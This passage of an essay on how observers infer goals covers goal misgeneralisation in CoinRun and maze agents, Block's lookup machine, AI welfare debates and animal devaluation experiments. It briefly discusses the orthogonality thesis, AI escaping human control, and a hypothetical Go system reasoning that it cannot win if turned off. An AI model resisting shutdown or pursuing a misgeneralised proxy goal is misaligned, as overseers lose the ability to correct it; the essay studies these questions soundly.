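In the example, this is 0.4 + 0.2 − 1 = −0.4, so the observer can't rule out B. If the treatments worked equally well at that blood pressure but more patients had it, the figure would become positive once their share passed two thirds. So an observer can better predict behaviour in new conditions if those conditions were already common in training.

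Watching the system in several environments narrows the possibilities. If the AI knows only that something about patients' blood pressure has changed, not how, the observer can't rule out any decision. The limits also widen if the AI has learnt its own idea of health instead of the official measure. If the AI's measure indicates health in at least 90% of the cases where the official one does, the worst case for A falls from −0.4 to −0.64. If the observer knows nothing about how the two measures are related, the worst case falls to −1, and past behaviour gives no information about the choice.

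### The coin at the end of the level

Training can leave a system's goal undetermined. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a neural network to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts on the left, avoids obstacles and monsters, and collects a coin. The coin was at the right-hand end of every training level, so "get the coin" and "go right" required the same moves.

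When the experimenters put the coin elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran on to the end of the level. It still played well but apparently pursued the wrong goal, a failure Langosco and colleagues call *goal misgeneralisation*. They also trained an agent in mazes with cheese always in the upper right corner, and it still went to that corner when they moved the cheese.

Since the coin had always been next to a wall, the CoinRun agent might have been heading for the wall. The experimenters tested this by letting it pass through the end wall. It reached the wall 114 times and went through every time, continuing to the right. But the part of the network that estimates future reward gave its highest values just before the wall, and these values did not clearly depend on whether a coin was visible. Judging the agent's goal by its movements therefore gives a different answer from judging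 it by its reward estimates.

In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment and counted how often the agent got a randomly placed coin. The agent got it in 59.13% of levels, while a simple program that kept moving right, with some random jumps, got it 55.50% of the time. The trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters could easily explain the small difference. An observer who saw only the agent's outcomes might conclude that it was after the coin and sometimes failed, but in one level it kept jumping against the right-hand wall while the coin lay in plain view behind it.

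The goal of going right predicts the agent's movements with fewer assumptions than the goal of getting the coin. The coin goal predicts the same movements only if the agent believes that coins are always on the right and keeps believing this after seeing a coin on the left.

Fairly small changes in training made a large difference. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents learnt to find coins anywhere after training with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level. Armstrong and colleagues used an algorithm that produced two candidate reward functions, and asked a person to choose between them by looking at two pictures. With that one bit of information and some further training, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels. The algorithm is proprietary, so this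 result is harder for others to check.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) explains why an agent can learn the wrong goal even when some training levels distinguish it from the right one. If those levels are rare, pursuing the wrong goal loses very little reward on average, so training does little to correct it. The paper recommends training methods that seek out the situations where the agent's score falls furthest below the best possible score.

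A system may also have more than one of the goals on an observer's list. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) describes experiments that changed the internal activations of a maze-solving network. Subtracting one pattern from the activations made the network ignore the cheese, and adding a different pattern attracted it more strongly to the top right corner. Because both the cheese and the corner influenced where the network went, asking which one was its goal seems to be a mistake.

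### Charity, history and design

Experiments can't always decide between goals that fit the behaviour equally well, either because no experiment could distinguish them or because nobody can run the one that would. Philosophers have proposed several other ways to choose.

Donald Davidson argued that we can interpret other people only by being *charitable*, which means assuming that most of their beliefs are true and consistent. David Lewis added that we should attribute reasonable desires to them. For example, we should suppose that someone wants a long life, and not that they want a long life unless they were born on a Monday, in which case they want one that lasts an even number of weeks.

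Charity rules out the saver who hates houses, which no experiment could do. Armstrong and Mindermann think people must rely on something like this all the time. Their reason is that people often agree about what others want, so they must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and that they couldn't have learned from observation alone. These assumptions probably work well for other humans, who resemble us, but they are riskier for unfamiliar systems. A charitable observer of CoinRun would have wrongly guessed that the agent's goal was to get the coin, since that is the point of the game.

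Another approach is to look at how the behaviour came about. In the 1970s, Larry Wright proposed that a system does something for the sake of a goal if doing it tends to bring the goal about, and if the system does it *because* of that tendency. This seems to give the right answer for the cat. This cat and its ancestors have caught many mice and few birds by crouching at holes, and that is probably why it crouches there.

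But Wright's test seems to give the wrong answer for the CoinRun agent. Running right became a habit because it led to the coin, and only the coin brought a reward. By this test the agent runs right for the sake of the coin, yet it ignores the coin when running right no longer leads there. As with the plankton that follow the light, the history shows what the behaviour was good for, which may not be the system's goal. A system can also lack such a history. Tugby notes that a system that came together by accident could arguably still be goal-directed.

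Designers' intentions have the same weakness, since the people who trained the agent rewarded it only for getting the coin. They are more useful for deciding what to test. Anyone who knows that the designers wanted the agent to get the coin, and that the coin was on the right in every training level, can see that the first test should be to move the coin.

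## What rational pursuit requires beyond a reliable outcome

Moving the coin can show that an agent is really heading for the wall, but not whether it does so for reasons, as the saver does when she puts money aside for the house she wants. Her saving counts as rational pursuit only if four conditions hold:

1. She represents the end. Something in her mind stands for owning a house, although she doesn't own one yet.
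2. She has beliefs about means. She thinks that monthly deposits lead to a house.
3. She makes the deposits because of this desire and this belief.
4. If either of them changed, and nothing else gave her a reason to go on, she would stop.

A thermostat arguably meets the first condition, since its dial setting stands for 20°C even when the room is at 16°C. But it has no beliefs about means. If somebody disconnects the boiler, the thermostat keeps signalling for heat, while a householder would notice that the room wasn't warming up and look for a jumper.

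A system can know more or less about the means to its goal. Müller (2023), in *Philosophy of AI*, compares how various animals might deal with a pane of glass. A fly keeps bumping into it, a cobra tries to get round it, and a cat may remember it from last time and take another path. A chimpanzee might realise that a stone would break the glass, and a human might look for the key to the door.

The first two conditions have to work together. Someone who wants an ice cream will take the one you offer her only if she recognises it as ice cream and doesn't mind owing you a favour. Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) credits this point to Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach, who used it against attempts to define each desire by the behaviour that goes with it. Robert Stalnaker instead defined desire and belief together. In a passage that Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) quote in *AI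 Wellbeing*, he says that to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. Taylor's chemists fit this definition because, if their beliefs were true, the element would exist and their search would tend to find it.

Many philosophers would add an intention to the list. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* describes Michael Bratman's argument that someone who wants clean teeth and believes a dentist would clean them still won't go to the dentist until they intend to.

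### Success and pursuit come apart

| | Outcome realised | Outcome not realised |
|---|---|---|
| **Pursued** | The saver buys a house. | The saver's bank collapses, and she never buys one. |
| **Not pursued** | A man who has never wanted a house inherits one. | His neighbour doesn't want a house and never gets one. |

The bank's collapse shows that success isn't necessary for pursuit, and the inheritance shows that it isn't sufficient. An observer who works backwards from outcomes sees only the left-hand column, where two people own houses.

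The top left cell also covers some odd cases. Suppose the saver has put aside half the price when she inherits a house herself. She pursued a house and got one, but her saving didn't cause her to get it. In an example from Donald Davidson, a man shoots at his enemy and misses, but the noise stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the enemy to death. Here the attempt did cause the outcome, yet it would be odd to say that the man killed his enemy intentionally. A common answer is that a result is intentional only if it comes about roughly as the person planned.

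### Having a reason and acting for it

In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Immanuel Kant described a shopkeeper who charges everyone, even a child, the same fair price. Duty requires fair prices, but the shopkeeper may charge them only because a reputation for honesty is good for business. In that case he acts in accordance with duty but not for the sake of it, and nobody could tell this from his prices alone.

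The shopkeeper might also care about duty without this being why his prices are fair. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Larry wants a haircut and a bottle of cream soda, and he can get both from Gus the barber. Either desire would make sense of his trip, but he goes for the haircut. Davidson argued that the difference must be that the desire for a haircut *caused* him to go and the desire for soda didn't. He challenged anyone who rejected this to explain the difference in some other way.

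Some philosophers have tried to identify a person's reason for acting by asking what she would have done in other circumstances. If Mary would have eaten her asparagus even if it had tasted bad, but not if it had been unhealthy, then she ate it for her health. Defenders of this approach think such facts depend on the purpose of her action and require no mental causes. Observers would run the same test whether or not that is right. For the shopkeeper, they could send in a confused tourist who is leaving town in an hour and will never tell anyone what he paid.

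The test can mislead when a second reason would produce the same behaviour without the first. A shopkeeper might charge the tourist fairly out of duty, but if he lost his sense of duty, he would still charge fairly for fear of the inspector. His prices would stay the same, even though duty is why they are fair today. The fourth condition is therefore good evidence for the third, but not equivalent to it.

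A desire and a belief can even cause the right action in the wrong way. Davidson imagined a climber holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and danger, and he knows that loosening his grip would achieve this. The thought so unnerves him that his hands loosen and the other man falls. His desire and belief cause the movement that would satisfy the desire, but he doesn't let go intentionally. Philosophers call this a *deviant causal chain*.

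One way to exclude the climber is to require that the behaviour be sensitive to circumstances. If he had been letting go on purpose, he would have shaken his hands free if the rope had stuck to his gloves, and he would have tried something else if he had noticed a safety latch holding the rope to his harness. His trembling hands would have done the same thing in every case. Harry Frankfurt proposed a related requirement, that the desire guide the movement while it is happening and not merely set it off.

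Both repairs bring back the disturbance test on a small scale. The saver may lose interest in houses next year, but if she mistypes the account number while making a transfer, she corrects it. Davidson doubted that anyone could fully explain in simpler terms what the right kind of causing is.

### A machine that looks up its answers

The frightened climber and a murderous one would behave differently if the rope stuck, so a test of behaviour could tell them apart. Block's machine is an argument that such tests, however many, cannot always reveal whether a system acts for reasons. The argument uses the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which.

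Suppose the conversation lasts an hour. The number of conversations that anyone could type in an hour is enormous but finite. Block imagines programmers who list every one of them in which the second speaker's remarks are sensible, perhaps by asking what his Aunt Bertha would say. The machine then works as follows:

1. The judge types a sentence.
2. The machine finds all the listed conversations that begin with what the two have typed so far.
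3. It picks one at random and prints the next sentence.

The machine replies sensibly to whatever the judge types, and it would have replied sensibly to the remarks the judge considered but didn't type. According to Block, it "has the intelligence of a toaster", and the intelligence in its answers belongs to its programmers. He compares it with a man who plays chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man plays brilliantly, but we can't judge his own ability from his moves.

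Block extends the idea from conversation to everything a person does, arguing that an intelligent being could have senses that register only a finite number of different inputs in a given time. A robot that ran on such a table could behave just like the saver. If the bank closed its branch, the robot would follow the table's entry for opening an account elsewhere. It would pass any test of the fourth condition, even though no desire for a house produced its behaviour.

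Nobody could build this machine. If the judge chose from only 1,000 possible remarks at each of 60 turns, the table would need about 10¹⁸⁰ branches, and the observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms. A definition of intelligence in terms of behaviour still fails, because a definition has to be right about every conceivable machine, including those that can't be built. But the machine's impossibility makes behaviour much better evidence of intelligence. A real system that copes with thousands of situations its makers never foresaw can't be looking up every answer, so it must be working at least some of them out.

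Block claims only that at least one kind of processing, looking up stored answers, doesn't amount to intelligence. He doesn't require a mind to work like a human one. If we met Martians who wrote for our journals and enjoyed our films, it would be chauvinistic to call them unintelligent because their brains processed information differently. A later reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, argues that the lookup machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner workings, reveals its lack of intelligence. Block had already considered that a machine whose table was written last year couldn't discuss this year's news. He answered that a castaway on a desert island couldn't either.

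### Two brains with the same score

In *A Tale of Two Animats*, Albantakis (2017) asks what a system must be like for its goals to matter to the system itself. Her animats are simulated creatures in a world of falling blocks. Each has two sensors, two motors and up to four elements in between. They score by catching blocks of size 1 and avoiding blocks of size 3. Fifty populations evolved separately for 60,000 generations, and 13 ended with a perfect score.

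In 6 of these 13, the network contained feedback, so some elements affected one another. In the rest, signals ran only from the sensors towards the motors. Anyone watching either kind would say that the animat was trying to catch the small blocks. Albantakis accepts that the description fits, but she calls the goal *extrinsic* because the description restates a scoring rule that the experimenter wrote.

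Albantakis thinks an *intrinsic* goal requires a single thing that could have it. She relies on integrated information theory, which measures how much a system's parts constrain one another. The measure, Φ (phi), is roughly the information lost by cutting the system at its weakest point. A network without feedback has a Φ of zero because at least one part is unaffected by the others. She describes such a network as a cascade of switches, and any boundary an observer draws around it is arbitrary. Elements that feed back to one another form a unit with its own boundary.

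If Albantakis is right, behaviour can't settle whether a system has intrinsic goals, because a forward-only network with enough elements and time could do any task that an integrated one can. Behaviour can still give indirect evidence that a system is integrated. When the animats had to tell apart four sizes of block, which takes more memory, they evolved more integrated networks. Albantakis explains that integrated networks do more with fewer elements, so a small system that handles a complicated world is more likely to be integrated.

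The step from being a unit to having goals is harder to accept. Integrated information theory is controversial, and even someone who accepts it could say that the saver's desire explains her deposits whatever the value of Φ in her brain. Requiring integration might not exclude Block's machine, because a machine that keeps track of its place in a conversation may well contain feedback. Albantakis treats integration as necessary but not sufficient, and says that even her integrated animats are a long way from having intrinsic goals.

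### Is explanation enough?

Dennett would say that Block and Albantakis are both looking for the wrong thing, because what counts is whether we need beliefs and desires to make sense of what a system does. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, takes a similar view of free will. He advises asking whether we have good explanatory reasons to view a system as an intentional agent that can choose between alternatives and control what it does, rather than looking for a mysterious inner property or for randomness in its algorithm.

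Shea, in *Representation and Agency*, contrasts Dennett's approach with realism, which holds that an agent must contain real representations that it calculates with. These representations might contradict one another. On Dennett's approach, an observer attributes beliefs and desires to make sense of a pattern of behaviour, so they have to be fairly coherent. Shea argues that agents characteristically have mechanisms that keep their representations coherent, which would explain why the two approaches so often agree.

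They seem to disagree about Block's machine, but this depends on whether the test is prediction or explanation. We can predict the machine's replies very well by assuming it thinks like Aunt Bertha. But to explain why it made a particular joke, we would say that the joke was in the table, and that a programmer put it there because it was funny. Aunt Bertha's beliefs and desires are part of this explanation only because the programmers had them in mind.

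Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini make a similar point about puppets. A marionette could behave in ways as complicated as any person's, but even someone who shared Dennett's approach would probably not say that it had beliefs. They suggest this is because the explanation of each movement depends on the puppeteer's thoughts about that movement. The same condition would exclude Block's machine, since a programmer once thought about each of its replies. So people who share Dennett's approach can agree with Block about the machine, but only if they consider how its behaviour was produced.

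### Can reason choose ends?

The four conditions don't cover whether a house is worth wanting. On the view named after David Hume, they shouldn't, because reasoning finds the means to ends that people already have, and a belief can't move anyone to act without some desire. A man who spends his life efficiently counting grains of sand makes no mistake in his reasoning, on this view.

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that intelligence of the human kind includes more than this. Their target is an argument that AI threatens human survival. One premise is that AI could come to exceed human intelligence by far and escape human control. The other is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis*, that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. Müller and Cannon think that each premise is true for one kind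 of intelligence, but that no single kind makes both true:

- *Instrumental intelligence* is skill at reaching a given goal. It could serve any goal, but a program that has only this skill at chess knows nothing of the world beyond the board.
- *General intelligence* includes stepping back from a task to ask what matters. A system that could escape human control would need it, but such a system could also question its own goal.

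Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who looks for the best way to carry out an order, with a general, who may decide that this battle isn't worth winning. They also imagine a vastly improved version of AlphaGo. Those who fear such a system expect it to think "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off", but never "Some things are more important than me winning at Go". Müller and Cannon find it arbitrary to assume that the system could have the first thought but not the second.

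But the system can reach the first thought by asking what would help it win, while to reach the second it needs some standard other than winning. Hume's followers would ask where that standard comes from. People who revise their goals usually have one already. If the saver gives up on the house because she would have to move away from her mother, she has weighed one thing she wants against another. The hard case is someone who has only ever wanted to count sand. Müller and Cannon believe that a human brought up this way could still come to see that counting sand was pointless.

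Even if Müller and Cannon are right about humans, that doesn't refute the orthogonality thesis, which is a claim about what is possible. It would be false only if reflection had to change a bad goal, and the fact that people sometimes change theirs doesn't show that. Müller and Cannon also consider a system that sees its goal is wrong but has no motivation to change it. They reply that this is an extra assumption that would need its own defence.

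Requiring a system to reflect on its ends seems too strict a test of whether it pursues a goal. A toddler who drags a chair to the cupboard wants the biscuits and knows how to get them, but hasn't considered whether biscuits are worth having. Reflection matters more for responsibility. Müller reports Frankfurt's view that a person is a being that can want to have different desires, as when someone who loves meatballs wishes he didn't. Müller leaves open whether a non-living system could reflect on its goals and recognise them as important.

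### Would a thermostat have interests?

On one popular theory of welfare, a life goes well to the extent that the one who lives it gets what they want. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini use this theory in an argument about *language agents*, which are programs that combine a language model with files of memories, goals and plans:

1. Language agents have desires.
2. Getting what one desires is good for one.
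3. Anything that can have something good for it in this way has welfare.
4. So language agents have welfare, even if they feel nothing.

Their main example comes from a simulated town that Park and colleagues built in 2023. One agent's description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The agent invited every resident, asked what they would like to do, and used their answers in its plans. Without the goal, it would be hard to say what connected these conversations. The agent also seems to meet the first three conditions fairly literally. Its goal and observations are English sentences in a file, and the language model uses both to plan what the agent does.

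The first premise is a problem if its notion of desire is so weak that even thermostats have desires. A thermostat seems to want the room at 20°C by Stalnaker's definition, since it acts in ways that would bring the room to that temperature if its sensor were right. Cooling the room by opening a window in January would then be bad for the thermostat. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini accept that quite simple learning programs have beliefs on some theories of this kind. They mention two ways to be stricter.

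One way to exclude the thermostat is Dennett's requirement that beliefs and desires explain a system better than its mechanism does. The thermostat is a borderline case by that standard, and it seems strange to rest moral status on so close a decision. The other way comes from the philosopher Chris Heathwood, who holds that satisfying a desire benefits someone only if they are genuinely attracted to the thing they desire. Warren Quinn imagined a man with a bare urge to turn on any radio he sees that is off. Turning the radios on does him no good, and a thermostat is much like him. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that an attraction might count as genuine if it comes from reasoning towards one's basic goals rather than from habit or compulsion. This would exclude the thermostat but not the party planner.

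Critics dispute each step. Bradley (2025) argues in *Cognitive representation and AI wellbeing* that the behaviour and design of language agents give reason to doubt that they have the relevant beliefs and desires. *Are current AI systems capable of well-being?* (2025) concludes that the leading versions of the main theories of welfare don't imply that any current AI system has welfare.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini use the condition about puppets to exclude characters in a novel, because the novelist works out what each character would do. But the language model in the simulated town also works out what a resident with certain goals would do, so one could say that it is writing a story about someone who plans a party. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini would presumably answer that the model is part of the agent, since they compare it to the agent's cerebral cortex. Whether that answer succeeds depends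 on where the agent's boundary lies, a question Albantakis wanted to settle with Φ.

In *Is consciousness required for AI welfare?*, Walter Veit argues against the third premise. He grants for the sake of argument that a system without feelings could have desires, and that getting what one wants can be good for a being that has welfare, but he denies that this is enough to give a system welfare. Health is plausibly good for us, for instance, and an orchid can be healthy, but it doesn't follow that an orchid has welfare.

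Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini try to show that consciousness makes no difference to whether a being's desires matter. They imagine a being that behaves exactly like a human but experiences nothing, then give it a single unchanging experience of a white field. This doesn't seem to make its desires matter any more. They think the same is true of a constant mild pleasure. Veit agrees about the white field but thinks a being with the pleasure does have welfare. He says satisfying its desires still doesn't benefit it, because the pleasure has nothing to do with them. If an AI felt satisfaction when it achieved what it wanted, he would accept that its success was good for it.

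We can't decide between these views by measuring AI behaviour. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing* (2026) reports that current models robustly behave as though some things were good for them and others bad, and adds that they aren't necessarily conscious. On Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's view, this behaviour could be evidence of welfare. Veit would count it as such only to the extent that it was evidence of feeling.

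Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini admit that we may never know whether welfare requires consciousness, and they recommend extreme caution in how we treat such systems. That advice is practical only if having a desire requires more than reliably producing an outcome. Otherwise, it would also apply to the thermostat, the fridge and the cistern.

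## Testing animals for beliefs and desires behind their actions

An animal can't tell anyone what it wants or believes, but an experimenter can try to change both and see whether its behaviour follows. In 1990, the psychologists Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson set two criteria that an action must meet before we explain it by a desire and a belief about means, as rational pursuit requires. For a rat that presses a lever to get food, they come to this:

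- *The belief criterion.* The rat presses because it knows that pressing causes food to arrive. If pressing stops having this effect, and the rat has had a chance to find out, it should press less.
- *The desire criterion.* The rat presses because it currently values the food. If it goes off the food, it should press less.

The philosopher Colin Allen and the biologist Marc Bekoff objected that no single experiment can refute a claim about an animal's beliefs, because one can always save the claim by changing some other assumption. In *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, Heyes and Dickinson (1995) accepted this but worried more that people attribute intentions too readily. People are tempted to see intentions even in a sunflower turning towards the light, so researchers need to say when they would give up such an explanation.

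### Spoiling the food

Adams and Dickinson reported the first successful test of the desire criterion in 1981. It had three stages:

1. Hungry rats learnt to press a lever for one kind of food. A second kind arrived from time to time whatever they did.
2. Away from the lever, the experimenters made one of the two foods unattractive by giving the rats lithium chloride, which causes nausea, after they ate it. Some rats became ill after the food they had earned, and others after the free food.
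3. The rats got the lever back, but it no longer produced anything. The experimenters counted how often they pressed it.

Rats that had become ill after the earned food pressed significantly less than rats that had become ill after the free food. Both groups had been ill, so a general loss of appetite can't explain the difference. *A Theory of Actions and Habits* (2019) explains that if the rats pressed because they knew that pressing produced a particular food, then illness after that food should reduce their pressing more than illness after the other food.

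This is the *devaluation test*, and it works only if no food arrives in the third stage. If the lever still delivered the spoiled food, even a rat that didn't know what pressing produced would soon press less, because each press would now have an unpleasant result.

| Why the rat presses | Test without food | Test with the spoiled food |
|---|---|---|
| It wants the food and believes that pressing brings it | Presses less than control rats | Presses less than control rats |
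| Habit | Presses as much as control rats | Presses less once the food arrives |

If the test is run without food, the rat has never experienced a press followed by something nasty. To press less, it has to combine two things it learnt separately, that pressing produces this food and that this food is now disgusting. Testing with food would be misleading, as *Stimulus control of habits* (2023) shows. Its rats had learnt which of two levers to press when a signal came on, and illness had then put some of them off the food. When no food came, these rats still pressed the correct lever as often as healthy rats did. They pressed less than the healthy rats only when the food returned.

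A rat can also fail the test even though it acts on its desires. In an example from Heyes and Dickinson, an experimenter makes hungry rats thirsty instead, expecting this to change how much they want sugar solution and therefore how often they press for it. The rats press as often as before unless they have previously had both the solution and their usual food pellets while thirsty. They seem to need to taste something in that state to learn how much they like it then.

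The same may be true of illness. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, taught 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, to get sugar solution. Eight were made ill with lithium chloride immediately afterwards, and the other eight six hours later, too late to put them off the sugar. In the next day's test, the rats made ill immediately performed the second action less often than the others, but the first action just as often. In a further experiment, all the rats were made ill immediately, and those that tasted the sugar again before the test also performed the first action less often.

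Balleine and colleagues conclude that a more automatic association influences the action just before eating, while an earlier action changes only after the rat has tasted the food again and discovered its new dislike. Similarly, somebody who got food poisoning from oysters might order them again and feel sick only when the plate arrives. Robert Rescorla found that rats pressed less even without a second taste. Balleine and colleagues attribute this to his equipment, because his rats didn't have to push a panel open to reach the food, so pressing was the last thing they did before eating.

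### Breaking the link between pressing and food

To test the belief criterion, an experimenter keeps the food equally attractive but changes the effect of pressing. Psychologists call this *degrading the contingency*. Suppose a rat gets food in 5% of the seconds in which it presses, and never otherwise. The experimenter then starts giving free food in 5% of the seconds in which it doesn't press. Food still follows a press as often as before, so a rat that merely associates the two has no reason to stop. But pressing no longer makes food more likely, so a rat that presses in order to get food should notice and slow down.

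A harsher version of the test makes pressing a lever counterproductive. Nelson (2006), in *Behavioural and Neurochemical Analysis of Stimulus-Response Habits in Rats*, describes a 1998 experiment by Dickinson and colleagues in which rats first earned either 120 or 360 pellets on each of two levers. Sugar solution then began to arrive at random, about every 30 seconds. Both levers still produced pellets, but pressing one of them delayed the sugar. The rats with less training pressed that lever less than the other one. The rats with more training pressed both levers equally, even though this meant they got less sugar.

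Pigeons can fail this kind of test in a stranger way. Heyes and Dickinson describe a pigeon that pecked at a small light because it had learnt that the light meant food was coming. The experimenters then cancelled the food whenever it pecked, and the pigeon gradually stopped. When food followed the light again, the pigeon went back to pecking. It went through this cycle twice in 40 trials.

The order of events doesn't fit Allen and Bekoff's suggestion that an animal in this position might go on believing that its action works, since it still gets food some of the time. The pigeon got its food by *not* pecking, and this success started it pecking again. A bird that was pecking in order to get food would have learnt not to peck.

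### The same press after longer training

In 1982, Adams reported that whether rats passed the devaluation test depended on how much they had practised. Some rats had made 100 rewarded presses and others 500. After illness had put them off the food, the rats with 100 presses pressed less in a test without food, while the rats with 500 pressed as much as rats that still liked it. Both groups slowed down when the lever began to deliver food again, so the rats with 500 presses had also learnt to dislike the food, but this didn't affect their pressing until the food arrived.

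The two groups would have looked alike on the last day of training, but the evidence suggests that one pressed because they wanted the food and the other pressed from habit.

The number of presses doesn't seem to determine whether an action becomes a habit. Nelson reports that Adams had other rats make about as many presses as the 500 group for only 100 rewards. They stayed sensitive to the food's value if the training took two days, but not if it took ten. Another group earned few rewards but received many free ones, and also became insensitive. How food depends on pressing matters too. A rat that gets food for every ten presses on average can double its food by pressing twice as fast, but if food becomes available about once a minute, pressing faster gets it almost no extra food. In a 1983 experiment, Dickinson and colleagues found that rats on the second kind of schedule formed habits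 sooner.

An overtrained rat apparently still knows what pressing does, but this knowledge has stopped controlling the action. Nelson describes experiments in which Simon Killcross and Etienne Coutureau inactivated the infralimbic cortex, a region near the front of the brain, in overtrained rats. The rats became sensitive to the food's value again. An overtrained rat resembles Larry, who wanted cream soda but went to Gus for a haircut. It has a desire and a belief that would give it a reason to press, but it doesn't press because of them.

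A single animal can also act from habit and desire within the same minute. All the rats in *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure is reversed by D1* (2013) received amphetamine before training, and some also received a drug that blocks dopamine receptors. Those given only amphetamine kept pressing for food that had made them ill. But rats whose food had made them ill, with or without the second drug, visited the food tray only 39% as often as before, compared with 109% for rats whose food had not. A judgment of habit or desire therefore applies to a single action, not to the whole animal.

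Long training doesn't always produce habits. Ruth Colwill and Rescorla found that rats stayed sensitive to the value of their food if they had learnt several actions for different foods. Klossek, Yu and Dickinson (2011), in *Choice and goal-directed behavior in preschool children*, found that choice mattered even after short training. Forty-two children aged three and four touched pictures of two butterflies on a screen to see clips from two cartoons. Half always saw both butterflies and could choose, while the other half saw one at a time. Both groups watched about ten clips from each cartoon. The experimenters then showed three clips from one cartoon five times, which presumably made it boring.

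In the test, both butterflies appeared and neither did anything. The children who had been able to choose preferred the butterfly that used to play the other cartoon. Those who had seen one butterfly at a time showed no such preference, even though they had watched as many clips, perhaps because children who always have only one thing to do rarely find out what happens when they don't do it.

*Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning* (2017) describes rats whose pressing was insensitive to devaluation at the start of training, the reverse of the usual order. Contrasts between two groups are also easy to overinterpret. In *Ethanol Seeking by Long Evans Rats Is Not Always a Goal-Directed Behavior* (2012), illness reduced pressing for plain sugar solution (17 ill rats against 11 controls) but not for a mixture of sugar and alcohol (17 against 13) on the same schedule.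 A direct test found no significant difference between the effects of illness on pressing for the two drinks, so the apparent habit for alcohol only could be due to chance.

### Trying to produce habits in people

Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues reported in 2009 that three days of training made people less sensitive to devaluation than one day did. Their 31 volunteers pressed keys for sweets and corn chips, then ate one of the two until they no longer wanted it. In *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (2018), de Wit, Kindt and colleagues tried five times to show that practice creates habits in people, using three tasks of their own and two close copies of Tricomi's.

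| Task | People | Shorter training | Longer training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid electric shocks | 74 | 2 trials per signal | 33 trials per signal |
| Avoid loud noises | 72 | 4 trials per signal | 48 or 96 trials per signal |
| Earn points | 43 | 32 trials per signal | 160 trials per signal |
| Earn snacks (New York) | 64 | 1 day | 3 days |
| Earn snacks (Amsterdam) | 51 | 1 day | 3 days |

None of the five experiments showed that longer training made people less flexible. In the first, the experimenters disconnected the electrodes from one wrist. People then cut their responses to the signal for that wrist by an average of 74%, but cut their responses to the signal for the other wrist by only 2%. The group with longer training didn't differ significantly from the group with shorter training. In the New York experiment, people with three days' training had pressed about 8,600 times on average,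 compared with 1,900 for those with one day. Both groups still pressed less for the snack they had just eaten their fill of and more for the other snack.

The training may still have been too short. Thirty-three trials with a foot pedal give far less practice than years of driving to the same office. The experimenters also told people that one wrist was now safe, which may have prompted them to think about what they were doing.

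These failures affect how we should interpret earlier studies in which people with obsessive-compulsive disorder did badly on devaluation tests. Psychologists had often taken this as a sign of unusually strong habits. But if practice doesn't affect the results, the tests may not be measuring habit at all. People could also fail them because they have trouble acting on their goals, and de Wit and colleagues think this may be true of the patients.

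Later experiments have had more success. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* (2023) trained people with a phone game in everyday life and found that longer training made them less sensitive to devaluation. However, the most engaged players tended to stay flexible, despite more practice and rewards. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* (2025) describes a task that reveals inflexible responses within about an hour. The first version of the task excluded about half of the participants and a later one about 30%, and nobody has yet checked whether the results match people's habits in daily life.

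### The wasp and the cricket

Philosophers often illustrate mindless behaviour with a digger wasp called *Sphex*. The wasp paralyses a cricket, drags it to her burrow and leaves it at the entrance while she goes in to look around, which looks like sensible caution. Then she comes out and pulls the cricket inside, where her young will eat it. If somebody moves the cricket a few centimetres while she is inside, she drags it back to the entrance and goes in to look around again. The French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre, who described this in 1879, moved one wasp's cricket forty times, and she inspected the burrow every time.

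Dennett and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter made the story famous. Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for behaviour that seems intelligent until somebody exposes the routine behind it. Dennett used the wasp to raise the worry that people might be sphexish too, in ways that are harder to expose.

In 2013 the philosopher Fred Keijzer went back to the original observations and found that they were less clear than later accounts suggested. Fabre had tried the trick on another colony, where the wasps dragged the cricket straight in after two or three interruptions. Later researchers, the last of them in 1985, also got mixed results. Digger wasps don't normally repeat the routine endlessly, but writers kept saying that they do.

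Even the forty inspections don't show that the wasp had no beliefs or desires. She left the burrow unguarded each time she went to fetch the cricket, so inspecting it again may have been worthwhile. Heyes and Dickinson's criteria also require making the cricket less valuable to her and changing what dragging it achieves, and Fabre did neither.

It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and see planning where there is none. *Portia* spiders take long detours to reach their prey, even when this means losing sight of it, and they seem to scan the ground first as if choosing a route. Okasha reports experiments suggesting that they only steer by the horizontal lines they can see at each moment. Heyes and Dickinson explain that watching animals in the wild can't settle such cases, because evolution has fitted their routines to their usual surroundings, where even a mindless routine will look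 rational. An experimenter has to create a situation in which following a routine and acting on beliefs and desires would lead to different behaviour.

### What could pass without a belief

The devaluation test rules out the simplest kind of learner, which engineers call *model-free*. Such a learner keeps one running score for each action and updates it after seeing the action's result. Becoming ill away from the lever doesn't change the score for pressing it, so a model-free rat would press as before until it received the devalued food.

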